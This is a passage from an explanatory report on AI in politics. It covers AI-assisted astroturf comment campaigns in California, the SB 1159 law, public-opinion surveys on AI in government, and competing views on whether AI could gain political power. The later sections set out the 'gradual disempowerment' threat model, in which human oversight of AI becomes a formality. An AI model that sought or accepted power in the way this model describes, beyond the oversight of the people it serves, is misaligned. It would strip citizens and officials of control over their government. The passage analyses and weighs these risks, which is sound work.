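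Most items on the board's agenda attract a handful of comments. The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reports that this one attracted more than 20,000 opposing emails through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick and took credit for the campaign in a sponsored article in a trade magazine.

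Klink has not disclosed who paid him. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas), which opposed the rules. This connection gives investigators a reason to ask Sempra about the campaign, but it isn't evidence that Sempra paid him. The firm has more than 100 clients, and Klink also runs a separate business.

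Whether AI wrote the emails is also disputed. CiviClick advertises an AI message generator with "auto-randomizing" text and unlimited subject lines, according to Futurism. But after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation in February 2026, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the newspaper that AI had not written the letters in this campaign. He said the product uses AI elsewhere, for example to help clients describe their campaign pages. He would not explain how CiviClick had produced the emails, citing confidentiality agreements.

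Many people still call the emails AI-generated despite Clevinger's denial. *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) does too, though its publisher, the Sierra Club, supported the rules. Clevinger has an interest in denying it, and his denial is weaker because he hasn't explained the method. But selling a message generator doesn't prove it was used in this campaign. The emails are public records, so someone could compare them. If they were a few templates repeated word for word, the campaign would hardly have needed AI, but thousands of different wordings would make his denial harder to believe.

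### Did the senders know?

Clevinger says CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database of advocates. If that is right, about 4% of them sent an email, which is a believable response rate for a well-targeted campaign.

The district's staff had doubts, so they wrote to 172 of the named senders. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it. Clevinger suggested that those three might have forgotten.

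Associations of Californian cities and counties later overstated the three replies. They wrote to the state legislature that "many" of the people contacted were unaware of the messages, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026). Even if the five people who replied had been a random sample, the true share of unaware senders could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They weren't a random sample, because people startled to see their names on a letter may be more likely to answer than people who remember sending it. The district was right to draw no conclusion about the whole batch.

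Staff also noticed that several messages seemed to come from different people but had the same CiviClick address. One email thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's chief executive, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. The platform may use a shared address to send mail for people who have agreed. The thank-you email suggests that nobody read it before it was sent, but a careless person could have written it as easily as a language model.

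### Did the emails change the vote?

The rules would have passed seven to five if two of the seven opponents had switched sides. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said the platform had "made the ultimate difference", but he said this in the sponsored article, which was in effect an advertisement for the kind of campaign he runs. When the newspaper asked him, he described the emails as one part of a larger effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules.

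Board members gave other reasons. Janet Nguyen said the rules would penalise people by making household appliances more expensive. In a statement published three days after the vote, Supervisor V. Manuel Perez (2025) cited the burden on homeowners and small businesses, under a headline about standing with local policymakers in the Coachella Valley. The headline suggests that mayors and councillors influenced him more than strangers' emails did. The emails may still have had an effect, because they were part of a campaign about the same costs and politicians seldom admit to yielding to such pressure.

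The board had heard the argument about costs long before. SoCalGas' *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024) objected in October 2024 to an earlier draft that, by the company's account, would have required electric heating in all new buildings and in millions of existing homes as their old appliances wore out. By the time of the vote, the district had scaled the proposal back to fees and sales targets. Two days before the vote, Antonio Villaraigosa, a Democratic candidate for governor, asked it to reject those too, according to San Diego Voice & Viewpoint. Ordinary lobbying by people who signed their own names was therefore already weakening the rules.

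The emails may still have swayed two wavering members. A politician who has heard from the gas company and the mayors might be unsure whether voters care, and could take 20,000 emails as a sign that they do.

Even if the emails did defeat the rules, AI's influence is only the difference between this campaign and the same one run on ordinary form letters, which lobbyists have been sending for decades. Klink's client set the aim, and the board had the power to ignore the emails. It is not known what AI contributed to the text or whether the vote would have gone differently without it. At most, CiviClick's AI could plausibly have made the campaign cheaper or its emails more varied.

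### When numbers count

American federal agencies aren't allowed to decide a rule by counting comments, so in theory 20,000 emails should not outweigh one that contains useful evidence. If a plumber writes that heat-pump water heaters don't fit in the cupboards of a common type of apartment, the agency has to check this and perhaps add an exemption.

The number of comments matters more when politicians make the decision. The South Coast board has elected and appointed members, and some of them, like Perez, also have to win elections as county supervisors. The volume of mail gives them a rough idea of how many voters are angry, but it is useful only if those voters exist and took some trouble to write.

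Officials have long used style as a quick test of how much effort went into a comment. Earthjustice's *Tell Bay Area air regulators to protect home appliance rules*, a campaign page from an environmental law group, tells supporters that decision makers look closely at messages in people's own words, then suggests sentences they could use. A language model can give every form letter a different anecdote and its own clumsy phrasing with almost no effort, and style then no longer shows how much work a commenter did.

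Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, measured how well AI-written letters pass as human-written. In 2020 they collected student letters on six issues, including guns, abortion, policing and taxes, and used GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to write hundreds more, some left-wing and some right-wing. They sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 US state legislators, choosing at random between human and AI letters.

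Legislators' offices answered about 17% of the human-written letters and 15% of the AI-written ones. On three of the six issues, there was no statistically reliable difference. The random assignment makes this much better evidence than anything from South Coast. GPT-3's writing was poor by today's standards, so the gap may well have closed since.

But Kreps and Kriner counted replies, not votes, and an office may answer a letter politely without acting on it. Their result shows that legislators' staff treat AI-written letters as they would letters from constituents, which is necessary for a fake campaign to work but not sufficient.

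### The campaigns in the Bay Area and North Carolina

The air district around San Francisco has had a similar dispute, over a rule that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that Speak4, a software company paid by a business group called the Bay Area Council, sent the district at least 85 letters. Speak4 advertises custom letters written by AI. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never written the letters in their names. "This was forged," one said. The Bay Area Council denied using AI.

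In spring 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the rule for a year. In one respect this is closer to a changed regulation than the South Coast vote was, because the letters had asked for more study of the costs before the rule took effect. But there were only 85 letters, and the Council and its members were openly lobbying for the same thing.

Green also found that the oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while the Council was campaigning against the rule. But the disputed letters date from 2025, according to Takemura, and the Chronicle had exposed them by March 2026, so the money probably didn't pay for them. It may have helped fund the rest of the campaign. The Council did not answer questions about what the money was for.

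In North Carolina, CiviClick sent emails in support of a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners wrote back to people they took for constituents, and those people had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. Writing back is an easy check that would have worked equally well on the forgeries of 2017, but it is much harder to do 20,000 times.

### The case for letting people use AI

A tenant who works nights and finds official English difficult can't pay professionals to write her objections, as SoCalGas can. A language model could help her turn a complaint about her landlord's boiler into a comment that an agency has to take seriously. The Assembly committee's analysis accepts this argument and adds that such tools may be especially valuable to people with disabilities.

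There is some evidence that people already use AI to write to the government. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by late 2024. They compared how often certain words appeared in these and older complaints, which gives an estimate for the whole collection but can't show which complaints used AI. The share was slightly higher in areas where fewer people have degrees, about 20% compared with 17%, which is the opposite of what one would expect if AI only helped people who already write well. However, people trying to get their money back have a stronger reason to write than people commenting on a regulation.

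A British service called Objector scans a planning application for possible grounds of objection, ranks them by likely impact, and writes an objection letter and a speech for the planning committee. Hannah and Paul George, a couple from Kent, designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a building near their home into a mosque. Experts told The Guardian that such tools could bring the planning system to a halt.

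Objector could well have more influence than a flood of emails. Planning officers, like regulators, have to deal with valid objections, so they can't dismiss a real breach of policy that the tool finds. If the breach is real, the system is working as it should, even if the neighbours are only looking for a pretext. But the objections cause delay, which harms people who aren't part of the process, such as those who would have lived in the new homes.

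AI help doesn't make participation equal either. It makes comments easier to write, but a campaign still has to reach people, and few tenants have a database of half a million contacts.

### Machines that read the comments

Agencies use software to handle large numbers of comments. The simplest kind finds identical letters, so that staff can read one and note how many copies arrived, but it misses copies that have been reworded. A language model can group letters by meaning, so that a thousand differently worded complaints about cost become one entry again. This removes much of the advantage of using AI to vary the wording when an agency weighs arguments, but not when a board member is worried by the number of emails.

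Sorting can also hide a point from officials, as ION's summaries could have done in Romania. If the plumber also mentions the price, his letter may end up under "cost" with 20,000 others. The British government tested Consult, the tool it later used on the water review, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. It reported that the tool found nearly the same themes as officials had. That result is encouraging for common complaints, but less so for a useful fact that few people mention, because such a fact wouldn't be a theme.

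*AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that several agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. This seems the wrong test, because it would discard the tenant's letter along with the forgeries and let through any forgery that a person had typed. Checking that the sender exists and agreed to the comment is harder but more relevant. South Coast is considering a secure portal for comments, and the Bay Area district may replace its email address with a website.

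### California's new law

On 18 February 2026, the day after the Los Angeles Times published its investigation, California state senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced a bill on the subject, SB 1159. No legislator in either chamber voted against it, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. It should take effect in January 2027.

The law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), has two main parts. It excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may request records, speak at public meetings or comment on rules, and it forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a human being has engaged with a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they don't send more than an ordinary person would.

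The exclusion may change little because, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, no agency treated AI systems as persons before. Cabaldon wanted to free officials from legal deadlines when a bot makes the request. "AI is not entitled to three minutes at the school board meeting," he told the Los Angeles Times in *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026).

Two civil-liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They feared that officials could ignore an inconvenient person by declaring her a machine, since the bill gave no criteria for telling the difference. Californians may comment at local meetings under an alias, so proving they are human could mean giving up that right. The legislature then added the protection for people who use AI themselves, which addresses part of the objection, but no procedure for deciding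 who is human. The law lets agencies use the verification tools that AI companies must provide, but the committee describes these as checking audio, images and video, so they are little help with emailed comments.

The ban on false representation applies only to people who use AI. If Clevinger is right that AI did not write the South Coast emails, the ban might not have covered them even if every name was false. It also would not have covered most of the forgeries of 2017. Existing laws did, and New York's attorney general used them to make three of the marketing firms pay more than $4 million in penalties. A ban on submitting comments in people's names without their consent, with or without AI, would have covered all these cases. CiviClick supports SB 1159 and says it already complies.

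Existing law might also apply to the Californian campaigns. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked the attorney general, Rob Bonta, and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns. No charges seem to have been filed by early December. An investigator could demand the contract, the client's name, the records of who clicked and any prompts, which journalists could not get.

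## Would people accept AI in political decisions?

People are more willing to let AI advise politicians than replace them. It is much less certain how many would accept more than advice, because answers depend heavily on the question. For example, two surveys only two years apart found that 46% and 15% of Germans favoured AI in politics.

### Seats for an algorithm

The best-known figure comes from the Center for the Governance of Change's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021). In January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, researchers at IE University in Spain surveyed 2,769 adults in nine European countries, China and the United States. They asked how people would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm with access to respondents' data "to maximise your interests".

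In Europe, 51% were in favour. Support was highest in Spain (66%) and Italy (59%) and lowest in Britain (31%). Over 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 liked the idea, while most people over 55 did not. Three quarters of Chinese respondents supported it, while 60% of American respondents opposed it.

The survey question was about giving an algorithm some of the seats in parliament, but the researchers summarised the result as over half of Europeans wanting to replace their parliamentarians with algorithms. Respondents could have said yes while expecting humans to keep a large majority. With about 250 respondents per country, the national figures could easily be off by six points, and 51% is too close to half to establish a European majority. The question also stated that the algorithm would serve the respondent's interests. No real system can guarantee this, and politicians promise it too.

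The 51% is surprising because, in the same survey, only about a third of Europeans said they would rather have an AI than a civil servant decide on their welfare payments or a work visa. Visa decisions follow fairly definite rules, so one would expect people to hand them to software more readily than a vote on taxes or war. The two questions aren't strictly comparable, but some respondents may have been reacting more to the promised benefits, or to their current parliamentarians, than to the idea of an algorithm making decisions.

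In 2019, IE University found that one in four Europeans would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country. Both the question and the list of countries changed over the next two years, so the results don't show that support doubled. The two German figures also come from different questions. The 46% comes from the question about seats, and the 15% comes from a 2023 survey about using AI in political decisions, which Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) cite in *With AI through the energy crisis?* The change of question is the more likely explanation for most of the gap, though ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and may have put some people off.

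### What later surveys found

*Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) is the most useful survey on the subject because it measures support for advice and replacement separately. Respondents rated each from 1 (no support) to 5 (complete support). Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the results of an American poll of likely voters under 40, run with the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank. The third set of figures in the table comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, which draws on repeated surveys in 70 countries during 2025.

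| Respondents | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 990 people in Britain, November 2024 (Pickering and colleagues) | AI helps members of parliament take better decisions | Average 2.12 out of 5 |
| The same | AI or robots take decisions for politicians | Average 1.40 out of 5 |
| 2,117 people in Japan, November 2024 (Pickering and colleagues) | AI helps members of parliament take better decisions | Average 2.48 out of 5 |
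| The same | AI or robots take decisions for politicians | Average 2.21 out of 5 |
| 1,496 US likely voters under 40, autumn 2025 (Rasmussen Reports) | An advanced AI controls most public policy | 41% for, 49% against |
| The same | An advanced AI determines people's rights under a revised Constitution | 36% for, 56% against |
| The same | An advanced AI controls the world's largest militaries | 35% for, 56% against |
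| People in 70 countries, 2025 (Collective Intelligence Project) | AI could decide better on my behalf than my government representatives | 37% agree |

In Britain, nearly four in five people rejected AI decision-making outright, and almost half gave even an AI assistant the lowest possible score. People preferred AI as an adviser to AI as a replacement, but both ideas were fairly unpopular. Japanese respondents were less hostile to both.

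The American result is surprisingly high, since more than a third of these young voters would let an AI control armies. But the pollsters introduced the policy question by telling people that many Americans are unhappy with how effective their officials are, and then asked them to suppose that AI continues to improve. An introduction about AI's mistakes, such as a chatbot inventing a court case, would presumably have produced a different number. The Washington Times (2025) quoted the question without the sentence about unhappy Americans, so its readers could not see how the pollsters had introduced it.

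### Do people trust chatbots more than their representatives?

The Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public involvement in AI, reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025), a newsletter, describes the result differently, saying that 58% trust their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trust elected officials to do so.

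These are different claims. If 58% of people trust their chatbot and 28% trust their officials, the share who trust only their chatbot could be anywhere from 30% to 58%, depending on how many trust both. The gap is large either way. But Project Liberty concedes that comparing chatbots with officials is a bit like comparing apples and oranges, which seems right. A chatbot can help a tenant write to her landlord without taking the landlord's side into account, but her representative has to deal with both of them and will probably disappoint one.

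The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* found that only 37% of participants thought AI would make better decisions for them than their representatives. The share rose slightly over three rounds between March and August 2025 but remained a minority. The participants may be unusually keen on the technology, since two thirds said they use AI for emotional support at least once a month. While 55% trusted chatbots, only about 34% trusted the companies that make them.

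### An experiment with wind turbines

Surveys measure whether people like an idea. In an experiment, researchers can show one group a decision made with AI and another group a similar decision made without it, then compare how legitimate each group finds the result. Lünich and colleagues did this in Germany in the summer of 2022, using a real dispute over where to build wind turbines.

The experiment began with 1,339 people, and 1,205 remained after the removal of those who failed an attention check or answered too fast. Everyone read a short, neutral explanation of AI, then one of four randomly assigned texts about how a region picks its sites. In two texts, a council of citizens made the first selection. In the other two, an AI system proposed the sites, using technical and geographical data and information on what local people would accept. In all four, officials at the regional authority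 had to approve the result. One text of each kind also quoted the economy minister, Robert Habeck, describing energy as a weapon, to test whether people accept AI more readily in an emergency.

The participants then rated, on five-point scales, whether people like them could influence the process, whether it was fair, whether it would achieve its goals, and whether they accepted the decision.

Those who read about the citizens' council thought people like them had slightly more influence. The council and the AI did not differ detectably on fairness, results or acceptance. Habeck's warning made no detectable difference either.

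The small gap on influence is striking because the alternative to the AI was a council of actual citizens, which is about as participatory as such a process gets. But the comparison mixes the presence of AI with the way citizens take part, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of AI. The contrast was also fairly weak. Readers of the AI texts rated the size of technology's role at about 3.6 out of 5, and the other readers rated it at about 3.2. If many people barely noticed the difference, the equal ratings for fairness are weaker evidence.

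In both versions, a human official had to give final approval. Lünich and colleagues report that people in several earlier experiments preferred this arrangement to AI deciding alone. But participants in the wind-turbine experiment read only that approval was required, and were not told how carefully the official gave it.

### Which decisions, and how much of them?

*How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence* reports three British studies on how much weight AI should have in public decisions. Participants wanted AI to count for considerably less than politicians, experts or ordinary citizens, and to advise rather than decide by itself. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites 2024 research in which more than 60% of participants would approve of giving AI 25% of the weight and politicians 75%.

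A quarter could mean one in four briefings on a minister's desk or 25 votes in a parliament of 100, and people who approve of the first might well be alarmed by the second.

Acceptance also depends on the kind of decision. According to the University of Southern Denmark's *Danes' support for AI in their interactions with the public sector*, a third of Danes would let AI decide instantly whether they get a building permit, but only a fifth would use it for a diagnosis. In *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara find the British and Japanese relatively open to AI in routine administration, but less so where a decision is complex or leaves officials discretion. Most political decisions are of the second kind. The building code largely settles whether a garage can be approved, but a town's choice between spending its money on a library or a swimming pool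 depends on what its people want.

Reading a little about AI can change people's views of its use in government, even for routine work. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025), 1,198 British participants read about tax administration, welfare claims and bail assessments. When a text described AI doing the work and stressed the benefits, average trust in government was 3.71 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.21 when officials did it. But people also felt more strongly that they were losing control over government decisions.

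Other participants read about the same benefits, followed by a paragraph on one of three risks: that the state might become dependent on the software, that the software's decisions might be hard to challenge, or that nobody could see how it reached them. Trust was then lower than with human officials, and the sense of lost control was about 5.4, compared with 4.14 with human officials. Between 66% and 71% of these readers wanted the state to use less AI. So a government that introduces AI with a list of benefits may win some support, then lose it when the opposition points out that the decisions are hard to challenge.

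### Is support for AI a verdict on politicians?

People who publish these surveys often explain the results as dissatisfaction with the current political system. Oscar Jonsson, academic director of the centre behind the 2021 survey, attributed its result to a decades-long decline of belief in democracy, according to Sharecast's *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute told The Washington Times that young voters overwhelmingly believe the current system is failing them.

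People who distrusted their government were no keener on AI in politics in either Britain or Japan, which suggests that distrust is not the main reason for supporting it. Pickering and colleagues asked respondents how much they trusted the government, from 1 to 7, and compared people who were alike in age, sex, education, political leaning, trust in other people and willingness to take risks. In Britain, people with the highest trust scored about 0.6 points higher on support for AI assistants than people with the lowest, but trust made no clear difference to support for replacing politicians with AI. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were more supportive of both.

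Attitudes to AI mattered more than trust in government. In a second analysis that took these attitudes into account, Britons most convinced that AI has beneficial uses scored about 1.4 points higher on AI assistants than those least convinced, and the effect of trust in government shrank to about 0.3 points. Pickering and colleagues also describe German research from 2023 by König, which found that people with populist views were more sceptical of AI in politics. This does not fit the theory well, since hostility to politicians is a large part of populism.

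The American poll offers no better evidence that people favour AI because they distrust their government. The Christian Post's *Survey* reports that 55% of self-described conservatives supported AI control of policy, compared with 41% overall, while a Republican president was in office. Conservatives may, however, dislike government even when their own side runs it.

These findings don't rule out disgust with politicians as a factor. Hardly anyone in Britain supported replacement, so there was little variation in support for trust to explain, and trust in the current government isn't the same as respect for politicians in general. A small group of very angry people could want algorithms in parliament without affecting the averages much.

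The 2021 survey comes closest to addressing corruption. Europeans said ending it would do the most to improve their belief in democracy, but the published results don't break down support for AI by how corrupt people think their politicians are. Comparing countries doesn't settle whether the two are linked. Sweden, the only European country that ranked better welfare above ending corruption, was mostly against giving seats to an algorithm, but so were Germany, Britain and the Netherlands, which put corruption first. A breakdown by perceived corruption would be especially useful in Albania, where Edi Rama promoted Diella as a cure for corruption.

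### From imagined cases to real ones

Few voters have supported AI candidates in real elections. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* reports that an "AI mayor" ran more than once in Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, and that its vote fell to 516 in 2022. The AI candidates in Cheyenne and Brighton also lost badly. But these results probably understate people's acceptance of AI in government, because a voter who likes the idea may still prefer a candidate with a party and a chance of winning.

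Survey questions also separate AI from the politicians and policies that come with it in practice. Albanians who dislike Rama have a reason to dislike Diella regardless of their views on AI, and a Porto Alegre resident whose water meter has been stolen may welcome the new law regardless of who or what wrote it. Surveys also usually describe an AI that works. The American respondents judged a hypothetical AI that had continued to improve, whereas Diella had not yet handled a tender.

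Using such systems may change people's opinions less than one would expect. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human or an AI manager. Weeks later, the experience had barely changed the workers' views on AI in government decisions, while factual information about the technology shifted opinion significantly. If this also holds for public services, millions of satisfactory conversations on e-Albania would do little to increase Albanians' support for an AI in the cabinet, and news of one badly handled tender could affect their views more.

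The preference for AI that advises politicians over AI that replaces them is the result most likely to hold in real cases, since it appears in different countries and with different question wordings. A prime minister who says he asks a chatbot for a second opinion, as Ulf Kristersson did, should therefore meet less resistance than one who lets it decide. But all these respondents knew about the AI before they gave their opinion. Porto Alegre's councillors learned of it only after they had voted, and people who accept AI drafting in principle could still object to being told so late.

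## Are these cases early signs of AI gaining political power?

Some researchers have described how AI could come to run governments without anyone deciding that it should, and several of the cases since 2023 look like early steps on that path. They are weak evidence that governments are on it, because the argument depends on states no longer needing people's work, and neither Porto Alegre nor Albania is anywhere near that point. The cases also fit the views that AI mainly strengthens whoever uses it, that governments will adopt it slowly and keep control, and that the titles given to AI are mostly publicity.

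### Could human control become a formality?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their governments even if no AI ever rebelled or sought power. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them in line partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work.
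3. If AI does the work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their votes and purchases also count for less.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble spreads between systems. A company that profits from replacing its workers can spend the money on lobbying for laws that let it replace more.
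6. If several systems drift in this way together, people end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

The argument depends mainly on the second step. A government funded by taxes has a reason to educate its taxpayers, and one that relies on soldiers has to consider that they might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. A state that taxed AI companies and policed protests with machines could still hold elections, but it would have less reason to care what voters wanted.

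Governments would have ordinary motives for giving AI more political power. Rival states would be doing the same, software costs less than officials in the long run, and an AI that stays under control doesn't take bribes or build its own following. Edi Rama promoted Diella on much the same grounds.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, public services may well improve, and politicians still formally make the decisions, but they ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. In the harsher one, people can't understand the rules they live under without AI's help, and the state treats human involvement as a source of error.

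The cases somewhat resemble the milder outcome. The Emirati plan would have AI suggest which laws to amend, ChatGPT wrote Porto Alegre's law, and Costa Rican legislators got wrong information from it about their constitution. But Ramiro Rosário had a team who could have written his bill in about three days, so his council did not depend on ChatGPT. A council that could no longer draft anything without AI would be much stronger evidence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex laws become, how large a part AI plays in making policy, and how well elections and similar mechanisms still affect outcomes. Porto Alegre's law is reassuring on the first measure, since it is a single article that any customer of the water department can understand.

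*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. AI has kept improving so far, but it is harder to accept that people would watch themselves lose influence and not stop it. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whoever holds back from using AI loses out to those who don't, and that the more people give up by following a restriction, the stronger their incentive to get round it. They still favour rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. Albania's Constitutional Court asked for this kind of oversight.

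### Does AI strengthen whoever uses it?

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, are more interested in which people gain power from AI. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) cites research finding that the American state legislatures with the fewest resources copied the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. Lobbyists, acting for their clients, offer free help to part-time legislators who have hardly any staff. An AI tool could help such an office as much as several extra employees, at far lower cost. In an interview about their book, *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), Schneier and Sanders suggest that AI's help could come with "fewer strings attached" than a lobbyist's.

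They also expect legislatures to gain power over governments. Ministries settle the details that laws leave vague, and AI makes it easier for legislatures to write those details into the laws themselves. American legislators have reasons to want more detailed laws. One study found that major laws were 65% more complex when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. In 2024 the Supreme Court also overturned the Chevron doctrine, which had given federal agencies broad power to fill the gaps in laws.

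The cases don't yet support this prediction. The Costa Rican bill that ChatGPT drafted left the amounts of its fines open, which would have let officials decide them, and under the US Department of Transportation's plan, the executive would be the one using Gemini. But the Costa Rican bill dates from 2023, and current models are far better at drafting laws.

The same tools also help people with narrower aims. The Washington Times (2023) reported a warning from Sanders and Schneier that lobbyists could use AI to write small changes to large must-pass bills in Congress. Legislators would struggle to spot these changes, which could be worth a great deal to the lobbyists' clients. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* adds that AI companies could also bias the text. According to *AI has a democracy problem*, Sanders and Schneier think that entrenched politicians, authoritarian movements and billionaires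 see AI as a way to "consolidate and centralize power", but that the public can use it to spread power.

This view is hard to prove wrong because it fits both a gas lobby that sends 20,000 emails and a tenant who gets help with one letter. It would be seriously weakened if AI regularly produced important results that none of its users wanted, but the cases offer at most small examples of that.

Sanders and Schneier consider the risks of AI-written law "not dramatically different" from those of law written by people. That seems right for any one law, but a popular chatbot could reach many more legislators than a lobbyist can. It could suggest the same 30-day deadline to every council that asks, without anyone lobbying for it. Sanders and Schneier also doubt that Porto Alegre's councillors would have acted differently if they had known who wrote the bill. Rosário, who knew the councillors,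 was sure they would have, but he also had to justify keeping the AI's role secret from them.

### Will governments adopt AI slowly and keep control?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, think so. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They distinguish inventing a method from building useful products, deciding to use them and spreading them through society. Electric motors did little for productivity for almost 40 years after the first power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings to benefit.

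In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but for many that meant transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider second opinions a sound use of AI, because even unreliable software can catch a mistake.

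That argument is also a good defence of Ulf Kristersson's habit of consulting AI. But it relies on malpractice suits, professional codes and regulators to keep doctors careful. A prime minister answers to parliament and the voters, who may never learn that he consulted it.

Narayanan and Kapoor nearly agree with Kulveit and colleagues on one point. They argue that if a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, the person usually ends up approving decisions without checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. They would rely more on audits, monitoring, limits on what the software can access, and automatic stops. In Albanian procurement, that could mean that independent auditors redo one award in 20 from scratch, the software can't alter a tender's conditions, and a tender freezes if only one bid qualifies. These checks would probably catch more problems than an official who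 clicks "approve" 500 times, as long as the ministry didn't choose which awards the auditors saw.

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic partly because of the market. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that Cruise, a self-driving car company, fell behind partly because it lost its licence. But a city council doesn't go out of business when it passes a careless clause. Narayanan and Kapoor also contrast cars with social media, where harms are hard to trace to the product and regulators have been slow. A badly chosen deadline in a statute is closer to the social media case, because the harm it causes is also hard to trace.

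In their essay, they also respond to an argument related to gradual disempowerment, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of how AI-related threats could accumulate until society collapses. They share the concern about slow damage, including concentrated power and democratic backsliding, but doubt that it would threaten humanity's existence. They also attribute this damage to people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, a view close to Sanders and Schneier's.

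Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, considers self-improving AI central to the disagreement. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replies that an AI can't remove external obstacles, such as regulation and slow institutions, by improving its own design. Another critic argues in *AI is not normal technology* that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make AI a continuation of earlier technologies.

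Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, which in 2025 they thought was nowhere close. That judgement now looks doubtful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026 and that each version directly speeds up work on the next, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about institutions has held up better. In September 2026, Albania's procurement agency said that the technical specifications for Diella's work on tenders had only just been drafted.

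### Are the titles a distraction?

Gazment Bardhi, one of Diella's critics, called it propaganda. On this view, appointing an AI can help a leader politically even if the AI doesn't work. The leader gets credit for a reform on the day of the announcement, and journalists write about the avatar instead of asking which officials will choose the winning bids. If something goes wrong later, the leader can blame the software.

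The claim about publicity is well supported, since Diella has had its title for more than a year and there is no documented case of it handling a tender. The claim that Diella draws attention away from the responsible officials is more doubtful. Few people outside Albania had reason to know about AKSHI before it built an "AI minister", and foreign coverage of the arrests at AKSHI emphasized the connection. The prosecutors don't seem to have been distracted either.

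A government that has spent two years promising an AI minister may feel it has to give the software some real work, even if the promise began as publicity. Publicity is also a poor explanation for Peter Kyle's questions to ChatGPT, which became public only because a journalist asked for them.

### What should each view lead one to expect?

The people who hold these views have written about few of the cases, so most of the table consists of inferences from their arguments.

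| View | Drafting | Office-holding | Advice | Public comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control becomes a formality | Officials can't write or explain laws without AI | Officials approve decisions they can't review, whether or not the AI has a title | Leaders rarely overrule the AI, and the same system advises at several levels | AI writes the comments and AI reads them, and they change little |
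| AI strengthens its users | Texts follow the aims of whoever wrote the prompt, whether legislator or lobbyist | The AI's decisions suit whoever configures it | Leaders get better support for their own plans | Well-funded campaigns gain, and so do individuals who lacked help |
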